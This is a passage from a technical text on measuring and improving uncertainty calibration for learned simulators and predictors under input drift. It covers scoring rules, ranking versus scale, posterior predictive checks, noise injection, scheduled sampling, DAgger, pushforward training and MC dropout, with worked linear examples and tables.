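The first term depends only on the overall accuracy of 64%. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy differs from that figure, and reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy. A rise in the reliability term under drift indicates that the confidences match accuracy less closely.

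The NLL penalizes underestimating the probability of a rare event much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens 1% of the time and a forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.01%, the Brier score is only 1% worse than for the correct forecast, while the NLL is 65% worse. The NLL is the better choice if such an event would be a disaster, but a few extreme cases can dominate the score.

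### Scores for numerical predictions

Coverage has the same weakness as the ECE. In the linear example, the target has a variance of 4.25, so an interval of ±4.04 around zero contains 95% of the targets. This interval ignores the input, so it keeps the same coverage under any amount of input noise. Evaluators should also report the average interval width, because between two predictors with correct coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast.

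The error-to-spread ratio divides the typical error by the typical stated standard deviation, whether or not that standard deviation comes from an ensemble. Its ideal value depends on how error is measured. For mean absolute error, the ideal is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ if the prediction is a calibrated Gaussian. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, use root-mean-square error, for which the ideal is 1. When the inputs in the linear example become noisy, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.78 with mean absolute error and from 1 to 2.24 with root-mean-square error.

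Standardised residuals keep information that the ratio loses. Each is an error divided by its stated standard deviation,

$$z_i=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and for a calibrated predictor they have mean 0 and variance 1. In the linear example, input noise of variance 0.25 and an offset of 0.5 both give a root-mean-square ratio of 2.24. With noise, however, the residuals have mean 0 and variance 5, whereas with the offset they have mean −2 and variance 1. The first pattern calls for a wider interval and the second for a shifted prediction.

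If the predictor outputs a distribution $F$, evaluators can compute $F(y)$, the probability it assigned to values up to the true outcome $y$. These values, called probability integral transforms, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a calibrated predictor. The calibration error for regression is a weighted sum of $(p_j-\hat p_j)^2$, where $\hat p_j$ is the share of transforms below the level $p_j$. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors a deployed model by raising an alarm when the distribution of the transforms changes, so constant miscalibration does not trigger one. This method still needs the true outcomes.

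All these averages can hide underconfidence on some inputs and overconfidence on others. Suppose half the readings in the linear example are clean and half have noise of variance 0.5, and the predictor outputs a standard deviation of 1.12 for every reading. The root-mean-square ratio is exactly 1, and the nominal 95% intervals contain 93% of the targets. But the intervals contain almost all the targets for clean readings and only 86% for noisy ones.

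The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is meant to find such problems. It sorts predictions into bins by stated spread, divides the gap between each bin's root-mean-square error and stated spread by the stated spread, and averages the results over the bins. Here it finds nothing, because every prediction has the same stated spread and all bins are alike. Lakara and colleagues point out this flaw and recommend checking how much the stated spreads vary. Some authors compute the ENCE from variances instead of standard deviations, which changes its value from 1.24 to 4 for the clean predictor on noisy inputs, so ENCE figures from different papers are often not comparable.

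The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and sharpness. It measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the true value $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2dt=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), it is strictly proper, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score. It has the same unit as the target and equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single value. The table gives expected scores in the linear example.

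| Predictor | Input | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% interval | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | clean | 0.50 | 95% | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Slope 2 | noisy | 0.50 | 62% | 0.70 | 2.73 |
| Slope 2, interval widened | noisy | 1.12 | 95% | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Slope 1.6 | noisy | 1.02 | 95% | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| Always 0 | any | 2.06 | 95% | 1.16 | 2.14 |

The overconfident predictor in the second row has a much better CRPS than one that ignores its input, because its predictions are closer to the targets. Its NLL is worse, however, because the NLL penalty grows with the square of the standardised residual. The appropriate score depends on whether a confident error is much more harmful than a vague prediction.

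### Ranking and scale

Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the predictor gives them standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but each error is ten times its standard deviation, so none of the true values lies within one standard deviation of its prediction. Multiplying all the standard deviations by ten would correct the scale without changing the ranking. A predictor that outputs the same standard deviation for every input can have the right scale on average, but it can't rank the errors.

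Ranking predictions by uncertainty is enough for sending a fixed number of the most uncertain cases to a human, or for choosing which new examples to label. The scale of the uncertainty must be right for setting a safety margin, as when a robot stays three standard deviations away from a wall, or for deferring to a human at a fixed threshold. If an operator asks for review whenever the stated spread exceeds 1, none of the four predictions above is reviewed.

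Spearman's rank correlation between spreads and absolute errors measures only whether larger spreads go with larger errors. The four predictions above have a correlation of 1, but none of their intervals contains the true value. A high correlation therefore does not show that a model is well calibrated, although *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) treats it as a sign of good calibration.

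Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, recommend replacing Spearman's correlation with the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). Evaluators remove predictions in order of stated spread, largest first, and track the mean error of the rest. They then repeat the process in order of actual error, again largest first. The AUSE is the area between the two curves, divided by the initial mean error. It is 0 for the four predictions above. In practice, 0 is usually unattainable because a spread doesn't determine how large a particular error will be. On data with constant noise, even the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59.

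In another test, the target randomly followed one of two branches, $0.5\pm\cos(2\pi x)$, plus slight noise. A deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, output one broad Gaussian that spanned both branches. Its AUSE was 0.007, close to perfect, because the distance between the branches determined the error. A model that could represent two branches had a much worse AUSE of 0.58, but its calibration error was 0.0018, compared with 0.0229 for the ensemble.

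Under drift, uncertainty estimates can become better at ranking errors but worse at predicting their size. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles to predict the energies of molecules from lower-energy arrangements of their atoms, then tested them on higher-energy ones. The AUSE, which measures ranking, improved. The ENCE, which measures calibration error, rose about fourfold, and about sevenfold for ensembles first trained on less exact energies that take less compute. Tolloso and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the errors being larger and so easier to order. On unfamiliar molecules, ranking also improved but calibration changed little, so a result for one kind of drift may not hold for another.

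### Scores by severity and by rollout step

An average over all severities or steps can look right even when the uncertainty estimates are wrong at the highest severities or the last steps. In the rollout with $L=1$ and independent errors of standard deviation 0.01, the total error after $n$ steps has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt n$. If the predictor always reports a standard deviation of 0.071, the root-mean-square error over 100 steps, its nominal 95% intervals have about 94% coverage over the whole rollout. Coverage is nearly 100% at step 10 but only 84% at step 100.

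The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on 16 types of corruption at five intensities. The methods had similarly low ECEs at low intensities and differed clearly only at high ones. Ovadia and colleagues therefore plotted the quartiles and extremes across corruption types at each intensity. Evaluations should also report results on clean inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts and found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

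Treating overlapping rollouts as independent overstates the evidence, as does treating many predictions from a few recorded walks that way. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 901 100-step rollouts if a new one starts at every possible step, but only ten that don't overlap. For a coverage of 95%, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points with 901 independent rollouts and 6.9 points with ten. The true standard error can be close to the larger figure because neighbouring rollouts share almost all their targets. Resampling whole recordings gives a more accurate estimate if there are enough of them.

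### The objection from posterior predictive checks

In *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, Gopal (2021) argues that calibration error is a flawed measure when a predictor is uncertain about its own parameters, because the same unknown parameters affect all its predictions. In his example, the unknown mean is $\theta\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the outcomes are $y_i\sim\mathcal N(\theta,1)$. Each outcome alone has the distribution $\mathcal N(0,2)$, so the predicted median is 0. If $\theta$ is in fact 0.5, only 31% of the outcomes fall below 0, rather than the predicted 50%, however many there are. The calibration error is therefore not zero, although the model gave the true $\theta$ a high probability. Conversely, independent outcomes from $\mathcal N(0,2)$ would give a calibration error of zero even though the model rules out such data.

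Gopal proposes a posterior predictive check instead. For an ensemble, the evaluator picks one member at random, draws an artificial label for every test image from that member's probabilities, and computes the ensemble's ECE on these labels. Repeating this many times gives a range of ECEs that are plausible under the model. The model passes if its ECE on the real labels lies within that range.

He applied the check to recalibrated models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 19 types of corruption. The table shows how many types each model passed. MC dropout makes each member by switching off a random selection of one network's units. The last row uses the same ensemble as the row above but draws a new member for every image, which removes the shared cause.

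| Model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Ensemble, one member for all images | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Ensemble, new member for each image | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Under zoom blur, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose steeply with severity but stayed within the range for MC dropout and for the ensemble with one member for all images. Gopal concludes that a high ECE alone doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty estimates are wrong.

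His argument is correct for a single test set with a single unknown $\theta$. Over many devices, each with its own $\theta$, half the outcomes in his example do fall below 0, so calibration across many independent cases of drift is still a reasonable requirement.

A model can also pass the coverage check by giving wide intervals, so Gopal compares their widths too. Passing the check does not make the intervals safe to use. On data from a power plant, MC dropout passed in all 20 runs, even though its nominal 95% intervals contained only 59% of the true values. An operator who set safety margins from those intervals would be wrong about 41% of the time. Gopal accepts that a low calibration error can still be a goal, just as high accuracy is.

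The check also assumes that one of the candidate models could have generated the data. Input-quality drift often violates this assumption. In the linear example, every member trained on clean inputs has a slope near 2 and an error variance near 0.25, so none could produce the error variance of 1.25 that noisy readings cause. The check and the calibration error would then both indicate a failure. Gopal's models likewise could not account for shot noise and Gaussian noise.

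Scoring several predictions jointly takes account of the valid part of the objection. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that joint predictions can distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data, while separate predictions cannot. In Gopal's example, the average of 100 outcomes has a variance of 1.01 if they share $\theta$ and 0.02 if they are independent draws from $\mathcal N(0,2)$. Both models make the same prediction for each individual outcome, so scoring predictions one at a time cannot tell the models apart. The difference matters whenever a rollout is used to predict a total over many steps.

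## Training on degraded inputs

If a predictor will receive degraded inputs in use, engineers can include similar inputs in its training data. In the linear example, they would add noise to each clean $x$ and keep the target $y$ unchanged. With noise of variance $s^2$, training finds the slope $2/(1+s^2)$. The table shows how the resulting predictors perform on clean inputs and on readings with noise of variance 0.25.

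| Variance of training noise | Slope | Error variance, clean input | Error variance, noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The error on noisy inputs is lowest when the training noise matches the noise in deployment. Too much training noise is worse than none, and every increase raises the error on clean inputs. Large simulators show a similar pattern, but the right target for a degraded input is less obvious in a rollout.

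### Noise injection in a particle simulator

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, trained a network to simulate water, sand and a sticky material they call goop, each made up of thousands of particles. For every particle, the network receives the last five velocities, the type of material and the relative positions of nearby particles. It outputs an acceleration $a_t$, which updates the velocity $v$ and then the position $p$:

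$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+v_{t+1}.$$

Training uses single recorded steps, with noise on the inputs:

1. Take five consecutive recorded velocities and the acceleration that followed.
2. Draw a random number with standard deviation 0.0003 for each velocity, and add the numbers up over time. Each velocity then has the noise of the one before it plus a new amount, as in a random walk.
3. Shift the positions so that they agree with the altered velocities.
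4. Subtract the noise in the latest velocity from the target acceleration.
5. Adjust the network to reduce its squared error on this target.

By the fifth velocity, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\times 0.0003\approx 0.00067$ in a container about 1 unit wide. This is roughly twelve times the trained network's one-step error on goop, so the noise resembles errors that have built up over many steps. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also tried noise on the latest velocity alone, the same noise on all five, and independent noise on each. When all four methods had the same variance at the latest velocity, the random walk gave the best rollouts.

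Step 4 determines what the network learns from the noise. Let $v$ be the true velocity, $n$ the noise and $v'$ the true next velocity. Plain augmentation would keep the recorded acceleration $v'-v$ as the target. A network that outputs this target predicts the correct acceleration despite the noise, but the velocity goes from $v+n$ to $v'+n$, so the error stays in the state, as in the recursion with $L=1$. The adjusted target $v'-(v+n)$ removes the error by making the next velocity $v'$. A network that outputs the next state directly needs no adjustment, because its target is already the clean next state.

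A network can correct only the errors it can detect. Suppose a state has two components that are always equal in the recordings, and training adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each. If their common value varies widely, its best estimate is the average of the two noisy components, with error variance $\sigma^2/2$. One step removes the difference between the components but leaves the error they share, because a state in which both are slightly too large still looks like a recorded state. Noise injection can therefore return a rollout to a plausible but wrong state. In the particle simulator, the earlier velocities and the neighbouring particles make some errors detectable.

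The network also cannot correct velocity and position at once, because moving a displaced particle back to its correct position in one step requires a wrong velocity. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues got worse results when they trained the network to correct position in this way.

### The cost in one-step accuracy

In the particle simulator, an intermediate amount of noise gave the lowest rollout error, while the one-step error rose with the amount of noise. Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates*. They trained a network to simulate DeformingBeam, a data set of bending elastic beams, with four amounts of Gaussian noise, and reported the root-mean-square errors.

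| Noise amplitude | Rollout error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.00028 |
| 0.0002 | 0.286 | 0.00033 |
| 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.00043 |
| 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.00070 |

Training with noise of 0.002 cut rollout error to about a fifth of its noise-free value but raised one-step error by 54%. A developer who chose the noise level by one-step error would have added no noise.

The smallest amount of noise made rollouts worse than no noise, unlike in the linear example. This may be due to chance, since Bazzi and colleagues give no spread for these results, and in some of their other experiments the standard deviation of the rollout error between training runs was nearly 40% of its mean. The improvement at 0.002 is probably too large to be due to chance. The best amount of noise depends on each simulator's units and typical errors, so developers have to find it by running rollouts on validation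 data.

### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Artificial noise resembles a predictor's errors only as closely as engineers can guess them. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2015 for networks that generate sequences, uses the network's own outputs as training inputs instead. At each position in a training text, the network receives the recorded previous word with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise a word it has generated. During training, $\epsilon$ gradually falls from 1, which corresponds to teacher forcing. The target is always the recorded next word.

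Ferenc Huszár objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that this procedure can teach the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and an ideal network. Take sequences of two words, $a$ and $b$. When the network generates $a$ itself, the target $b$ still comes from the recording, which may have started with a different word. The target is then independent of the input. If the network generates first words with the right frequencies, its best prediction for the second word is

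$$Q(b\mid a)=\epsilon\,P(b\mid a)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(b).$$

Suppose the recordings contain only "good morning" and "thank you", equally often. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the best network continues "good" with "morning" 75% of the time and with "you" 25% of the time. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, its choice of second word stops depending on the first, and half of its sequences are nonsense. A network trained with teacher forcing would have learned the right continuations.

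The objection matters most when one history allows many different continuations. In a deterministic physical system, the recorded next state is still a sensible target if the predicted state has only a small error. The results of Green and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, though two series are too few to confirm it. Scheduled sampling improved rollouts on the simulated Mackey-Glass series and slightly worsened them on the electricity transformer data.

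### Finding targets for self-generated states

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, avoids mismatched targets by asking an expert for new ones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011 for imitation learning:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Run the policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the new examples to the data, train again and return to step 2.

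With DAgger, a driving policy would get examples of a car near the edge of the road, together with the steering that brings it back. The expected gap between the policy's performance and the expert's can then grow only linearly with the number of steps, instead of quadratically, if the policy learns the expert's answers well and recovering from a mistake worsens performance only by a limited amount.

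For a learned simulator, the expert is the true system. Engineers can restart a conventional simulator from a predicted state and record what happens next, but this takes computing time, and the predicted state may be physically impossible. With a real robot, they could hardly reproduce a predicted posture mid-stride. The Data as Demonstrator method (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) uses only the existing recordings, pairing the predicted state at step $n$ with the recorded state at step $n+1$.

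The choice of target changes what a predictor learns, as the system $F(x)=0.9x+0.1$ from the section on simulating drift shows. All its recordings stay at $x=1$, and predictor A, which outputs $x+0.005$, drifts upwards from there. Suppose engineers save the states from A's rollout and fit a new straight line to them. With DAgger, the targets lie on the true line, so the new predictor is $0.9x+0.1$. With Data as Demonstrator, every target is 1, so the new predictor always outputs 1. Both predictors stay at 1 in a rollout that starts there. But if the system starts at 1.2, it moves to 1.18, and the Data as Demonstrator predictor is off by 0.18 because it returns to the recorded path in one step, while the system returns gradually.

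### Unrolling and the pushforward trick

Multi-step unrolling runs a short rollout during training and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error of the whole rollout. Lee, Menne and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction*, use it to train networks that simulate the lithium concentrations and electric potentials inside a battery. Starting from a true state $x_t$, the network predicts the next $K$ states from its own outputs, and the loss is

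$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert x_{t+k}-\hat x_{t+k}\big\rVert^2 .$$

One battery study trains with unrolling at $K=10$, which covers ten seconds of battery time, and adds Gaussian noise of 1.5% of each variable's range to the inputs. The best of its four architectures had an average error of 3% of the variables' range after 300 steps. All four were trained the same way, so this figure does not measure how much the unrolling contributed.

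The parameters $\theta$ affect the second prediction, $\hat x_2=G_\theta(\hat x_1)$, in two ways:

$$\frac{d\hat x_2}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial\theta}(\hat x_1)+J(\hat x_1)\,\frac{d\hat x_1}{d\theta}.$$

The first term changes how the network responds to a self-generated input, and the second changes the input itself to improve the next prediction. This is useful, but over many steps the derivatives pass through the same Jacobians that amplify errors. If each Jacobian multiplies them by 1.1, they grow by a factor of 2.6 over ten steps and nearly 14,000 over a hundred. The computer must also keep every step's intermediate results in memory. Lee and colleagues cap the size of the gradient to keep training stable.

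Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues give a further reason to train on single steps. Training on rollouts may lead a network with limited capacity to make larger one-step errors if these reduce errors later in the rollout. They imagine a frictionless pendulum that always starts at rest in the training data. The network could encode the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions, and set the velocity to zero whenever the pendulum returned there. This would improve long rollouts but fail for a pendulum that starts with a push. In their experience, training on short rollouts may also carry over to long ones less well than noise injection.

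The pushforward trick, which Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling introduced in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022), drops the second term. The network first predicts one or more steps from a true state. The training program then treats the result as a fixed input (known as stopping the gradient), compares the next prediction with the recorded state, and computes derivatives for that last step only. The network's current errors replace artificial noise. The targets are the same as in Data as Demonstrator, but the program generates new inputs with the current network for every update. Memory use stays at the level of one-step training. Stopping the gradient removes the direct incentive to hide information in earlier predictions, but it also removes the useful pressure to make predictions that are easy to continue from.

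The neutrino solver in the section on recalibration also uses pushforward training. In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, Huang and Greenberg (2025) compared pushforward training with building symmetries and conservation laws into networks that simulate fluids. The constrained networks did better than unconstrained ones trained with pushforward, and adding pushforward to the constrained networks improved them further. They note that there is no clear consensus on which remedies for unstable rollouts work best.

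### Rollout training on a robot's recordings

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares rollout training with teacher forcing on the Robotic World Model, the four-legged robot simulator described at the start. The simulator's developers, Li, Krause and Hutter, claim that training on the model's own rollouts gives lower errors at long horizons. Before training, Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its losses and gradients matched those of the released code.

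The released data consist of ten 20-second recordings with a total of 10,000 states, 0.13% of the amount used in the original training. Singh divided the recordings into five pairs. For each pair, both kinds of model trained on the other eight recordings, with three random seeds each, then made predictions for the held-out pair. The rollout-trained models received 32 recorded states and learned to predict the next eight steps from their own outputs.

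Over 368 steps, teacher forcing had 5.9 times the error of rollout training, measured as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. The gap was 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 3.5. Rollout training had lower error on all ten held-out recordings. If the methods were equally good, the probability of one method winning on all ten would be $2/2^{10}\approx 0.002$. This calculation treats the recordings as independent tests, but models for different pairs shared most of their training data.

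The factor of 5.9 compares a model that works with one that has become useless. On the one pair for which Singh reports this baseline, always predicting the average training state gave a normalised error of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for rollout training and 3.8 for teacher forcing. Rollout training's advantage also extended far beyond the eight steps used in training, which counts against the general concern that short training rollouts do not help with long ones.

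At a single step, teacher forcing instead had the lower error, by 0.009 on 300 short windows (interval 0.005 to 0.013). This reversal held on only six of the ten recordings, so it is much less certain than the result at 368 steps.

Rollout training did not work for every architecture. In Singh's versions, it reduced the normalised error at 368 steps from 110 to 1.4 for a plain feed-forward network and from 13 to 2.0 for a transformer, but both remained worse than predicting the average. A recurrent state-space model failed with either kind of training. Singh had not tuned these models, so their failures may be weak evidence about the architectures. The main result comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground.

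### Choosing between one-step and long-run accuracy

Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, explain why methods that stabilise rollouts tend to cost one-step accuracy. They consider a system with a finite number of states. Let $M_i$ be the true probabilities of the next state when the present state is $i$, and let $\mu$ be the long-run frequencies of the states. The learned versions are $\hat M_i$ and $\hat\mu$. Liu and colleagues define two errors,

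$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_i\mu_i\,D(M_i\,\|\,\hat M_i),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{OOD}}=\tilde D(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu),$$

where $D$ and $\tilde D$ measure the difference between two distributions. The conditional error is the one-step error from true states. The out-of-distribution error compares the states that the model visits in a long rollout with those that the real system visits.

Suppose the weather is either dry or wet, and either kind changes to the other with a probability of 1% a day. In the long run, half of all days are dry. A learned model has the right probability for dry days but gives wet days a 3% chance of turning dry. Its rollouts are dry 75% of the time. Now let the model ignore the present weather with probability $\lambda$ and instead draw the next day from the true long-run frequencies. With total variation distance as the measure, the errors are:

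| $\lambda$ | Conditional error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0 |

At $\lambda=1$, the model gets the share of dry days right but cannot forecast tomorrow. This is also the extreme case in Huszár's objection, where the network ignores the previous word. A perfect model would have neither error, so the trade-off exists only for imperfect ones.

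In a simulator with continuous states, noise on the previous state has the role of $\lambda$. With no noise, the model predicts from the exact previous state. With overwhelming noise, the previous state carries no information and the model can only generate a typical state of the system. Most methods fix the amount of noise in advance. Liu and colleagues built a diffusion model, the Self-refining Neural Surrogate, that chooses it at every step. In training, the network receives pairs of neighbouring states with independent, random amounts of noise. It learns to estimate the noise in each state and also how much noise there is, without being told. In use, the method corrects the output of another simulator:

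1. The other simulator predicts the next state from the previous one.
2. The network estimates a noise level for each of the two states.
3. The program adds fresh noise to each state at its estimated level.
4. The network removes the noise from the previous state first, and then from the new one.

If both states look like training data, the estimated levels are low and the correction is small. If the rollout has drifted, the estimated levels are higher, and the correction erases more detail and replaces it with detail typical of the training data.

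The other simulator was accurate at first on Kolmogorov flow, a turbulent flow with a steady driving force, but eventually produced invalid numbers. With the corrections, rollouts of 15,000 steps kept a realistic distribution of energy between large and small eddies. Thermalizer, an earlier correction method that ignores the previous state, did this about as well. As expected, the new method reproduced step-to-step changes better, and it did not require hand-chosen noise levels. It also worked for 20,000 steps on a two-layer model of the ocean and atmosphere, although the network needed additional components. The competing methods failed there with their published training procedures, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might have helped.

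The evidence for long-run accuracy is mostly qualitative, because Liu and colleagues found no suitable single measure for such long simulations. They tested the method only as a correction to another simulator, since generating every state from pure noise would have taken too much computation. The network learned to recognise Gaussian noise, but a drifting simulator's errors have a different structure. The network's noise estimate is therefore an extrapolation when the simulator has drifted and correction is most needed.

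### Effects on the stated uncertainty

Degraded training inputs increase the variance predicted by a network trained with the likelihood loss from the section on noisy inputs. In the linear example, training noise of variance 0.25 raises the predicted variance from 0.25 to 1.05. The 95% intervals then contain 95% of the targets when the inputs have that same amount of noise, but 99.8% when the inputs are clean and only 88% when the noise variance is 0.5.

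Training on a mixture of clean and degraded inputs helps if the network can estimate how degraded each input is. If the training data includes grainy photographs, the network can learn how errors increase with grain. In the linear example, a single reading gives almost no information about its own noise, so the intervals remain too wide for clean readings and too narrow for noisy ones.

Unrolling has the same limitation. In the recursion with $L=1$, independent errors with standard deviation 0.01 add up, and the network cannot detect them. If it trains on ten-step rollouts and outputs one standard deviation for all steps, the best value is 0.023, and at step 100 the nominal 95% intervals contain only about 35% of the true values. Giving the network the step number would help within the ten steps, but the network would have to extrapolate to later steps.

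Many simulators, including those of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, are trained with squared error and output no variance. In the Robotic World Model, rollout training and teacher forcing share a loss that drives the predicted variance towards zero, as the section on separately trained ensembles explains.

### Why robustness to one fault may not carry over to another

Training on one kind of degradation teaches a predictor to correct for that kind. In the linear example, training on noise teaches the predictor to shrink its output. The table compares this noise-trained predictor with the clean predictor on the four faults from the section on simulating drift. The clean predictor had the same mean squared error on all four.

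| Fault | Trained on clean inputs | Trained on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Noise of variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Offset of 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Reading is $0.5x$ | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Reading is one step late | 1.25 | 1.21 |

Training on noisy inputs shrinks the predictor's output, which reduces the error from noise and happens to reduce the error from the offset too. When the instrument reads half the true value, the output is already too small, so shrinking it further makes the error worse.

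With several inputs, the correction also depends on how their errors are related. The network that averaged two equal components could halve the variance of independent noise, but averaging removes none of an error that both components share. A network trained on independent noise can therefore fail on its own errors, which neighbouring particles and successive steps tend to share. Random-walk noise worked well in the particle simulator, which fits this explanation because it resembles accumulated error more than the other three kinds of noise do. The image classifiers of Sabour and colleagues had a similar limit, since they improved much more on unseen corruptions that resembled the training ones than on those that did not.

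Singh found that the released evaluation code for the Robotic World Model accidentally gave the network each joint command one step late. This made the released model's error 55% higher at one step and 37% higher over 32 steps than with correctly timed commands. Beyond 100 steps, the difference was too uncertain to measure. In training, the model receives its own predicted states, but the joint commands always come from outside the model and arrive on time. Singh's own models, which were trained with correctly timed commands, also became less accurate when the commands came late.

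## Dropout-based ensembles

A simulator trained with dropout can provide an uncertainty estimate without further training, even if the network does not output one. At each training step, dropout randomly sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and divides the remaining outputs by $1-p$ to keep the average the same. This reduces overfitting because no unit can rely on particular other units. Dropout is normally switched off after training so that the same input always gives the same output.

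MC dropout (Monte Carlo dropout) leaves it on:

1. Draw a mask, a random choice of units to remove, and compute the network's output $\hat y_1$ for the input $x$.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are $T$ outputs.
3. Use their mean as the prediction.
4. Add their variance to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ of the target.

In symbols,

$$\bar y(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t(x),\qquad s^2(x)=\sigma^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_t(x)-\bar y(x)\big)^2 .$$

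The variance between passes represents only the uncertainty about the model, so the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) adds the noise in the data before counting how many observations fall inside the band.

A few passes are enough to estimate the mean, but estimating the variance takes more. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation has a sampling error of about 24% with 10 passes, 10% with 50 and 2% with 1,000.

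### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian treats the weights $\omega$ of a network as unknown quantities. They have a prior distribution $p(\omega)$ before any data arrive and a posterior distribution afterwards, and the prediction is an average over the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member $q(\omega)$ of a simpler family, found by minimising

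$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards a good fit and the second keeps $q$ near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, choose a $q$ that sets random columns of each weight matrix to zero, as dropout does. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, then approximately minimises this expression. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds each function's output into the next. Under this interpretation, each masked pass uses one draw from the approximate posterior, and disagreement between passes measures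 epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard regression data sets, and MC dropout assigned the highest likelihood to the true values on all ten. They had tuned the noise variance on validation data. The test inputs came from random splits, so the comparison covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

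Under the approximate distribution $q$, a unit is either absent or fully present, so $q$ cannot represent a weight that is probably between 1.9 and 2.1.

### The linear example under dropout

Let the clean predictor from the linear example keep its weight of 2, and apply dropout to its single input at a rate of 0.1. With probability 0.9 the output is $2x/0.9$, and otherwise it is 0. The mean is still $2x$, and the variance between passes is

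$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(2x)^2=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 4x^2\approx 0.444\,x^2 .$$

On clean inputs, $x^2$ averages 1 and the dropout variance averages 0.444. When the instrument adds noise of variance 0.25, the squared reading averages 1.25 and the dropout variance averages 0.556. The dropout variance rises by only 0.111, while the true error variance rises by 1.0. The table uses the sum of the dropout variance and the noise variance of 0.25 as the variance of a Gaussian.

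| Input | Average stated variance | Actual error variance | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.69 | 0.25 | 98% |
| noisy | 0.81 | 1.25 | 81% |

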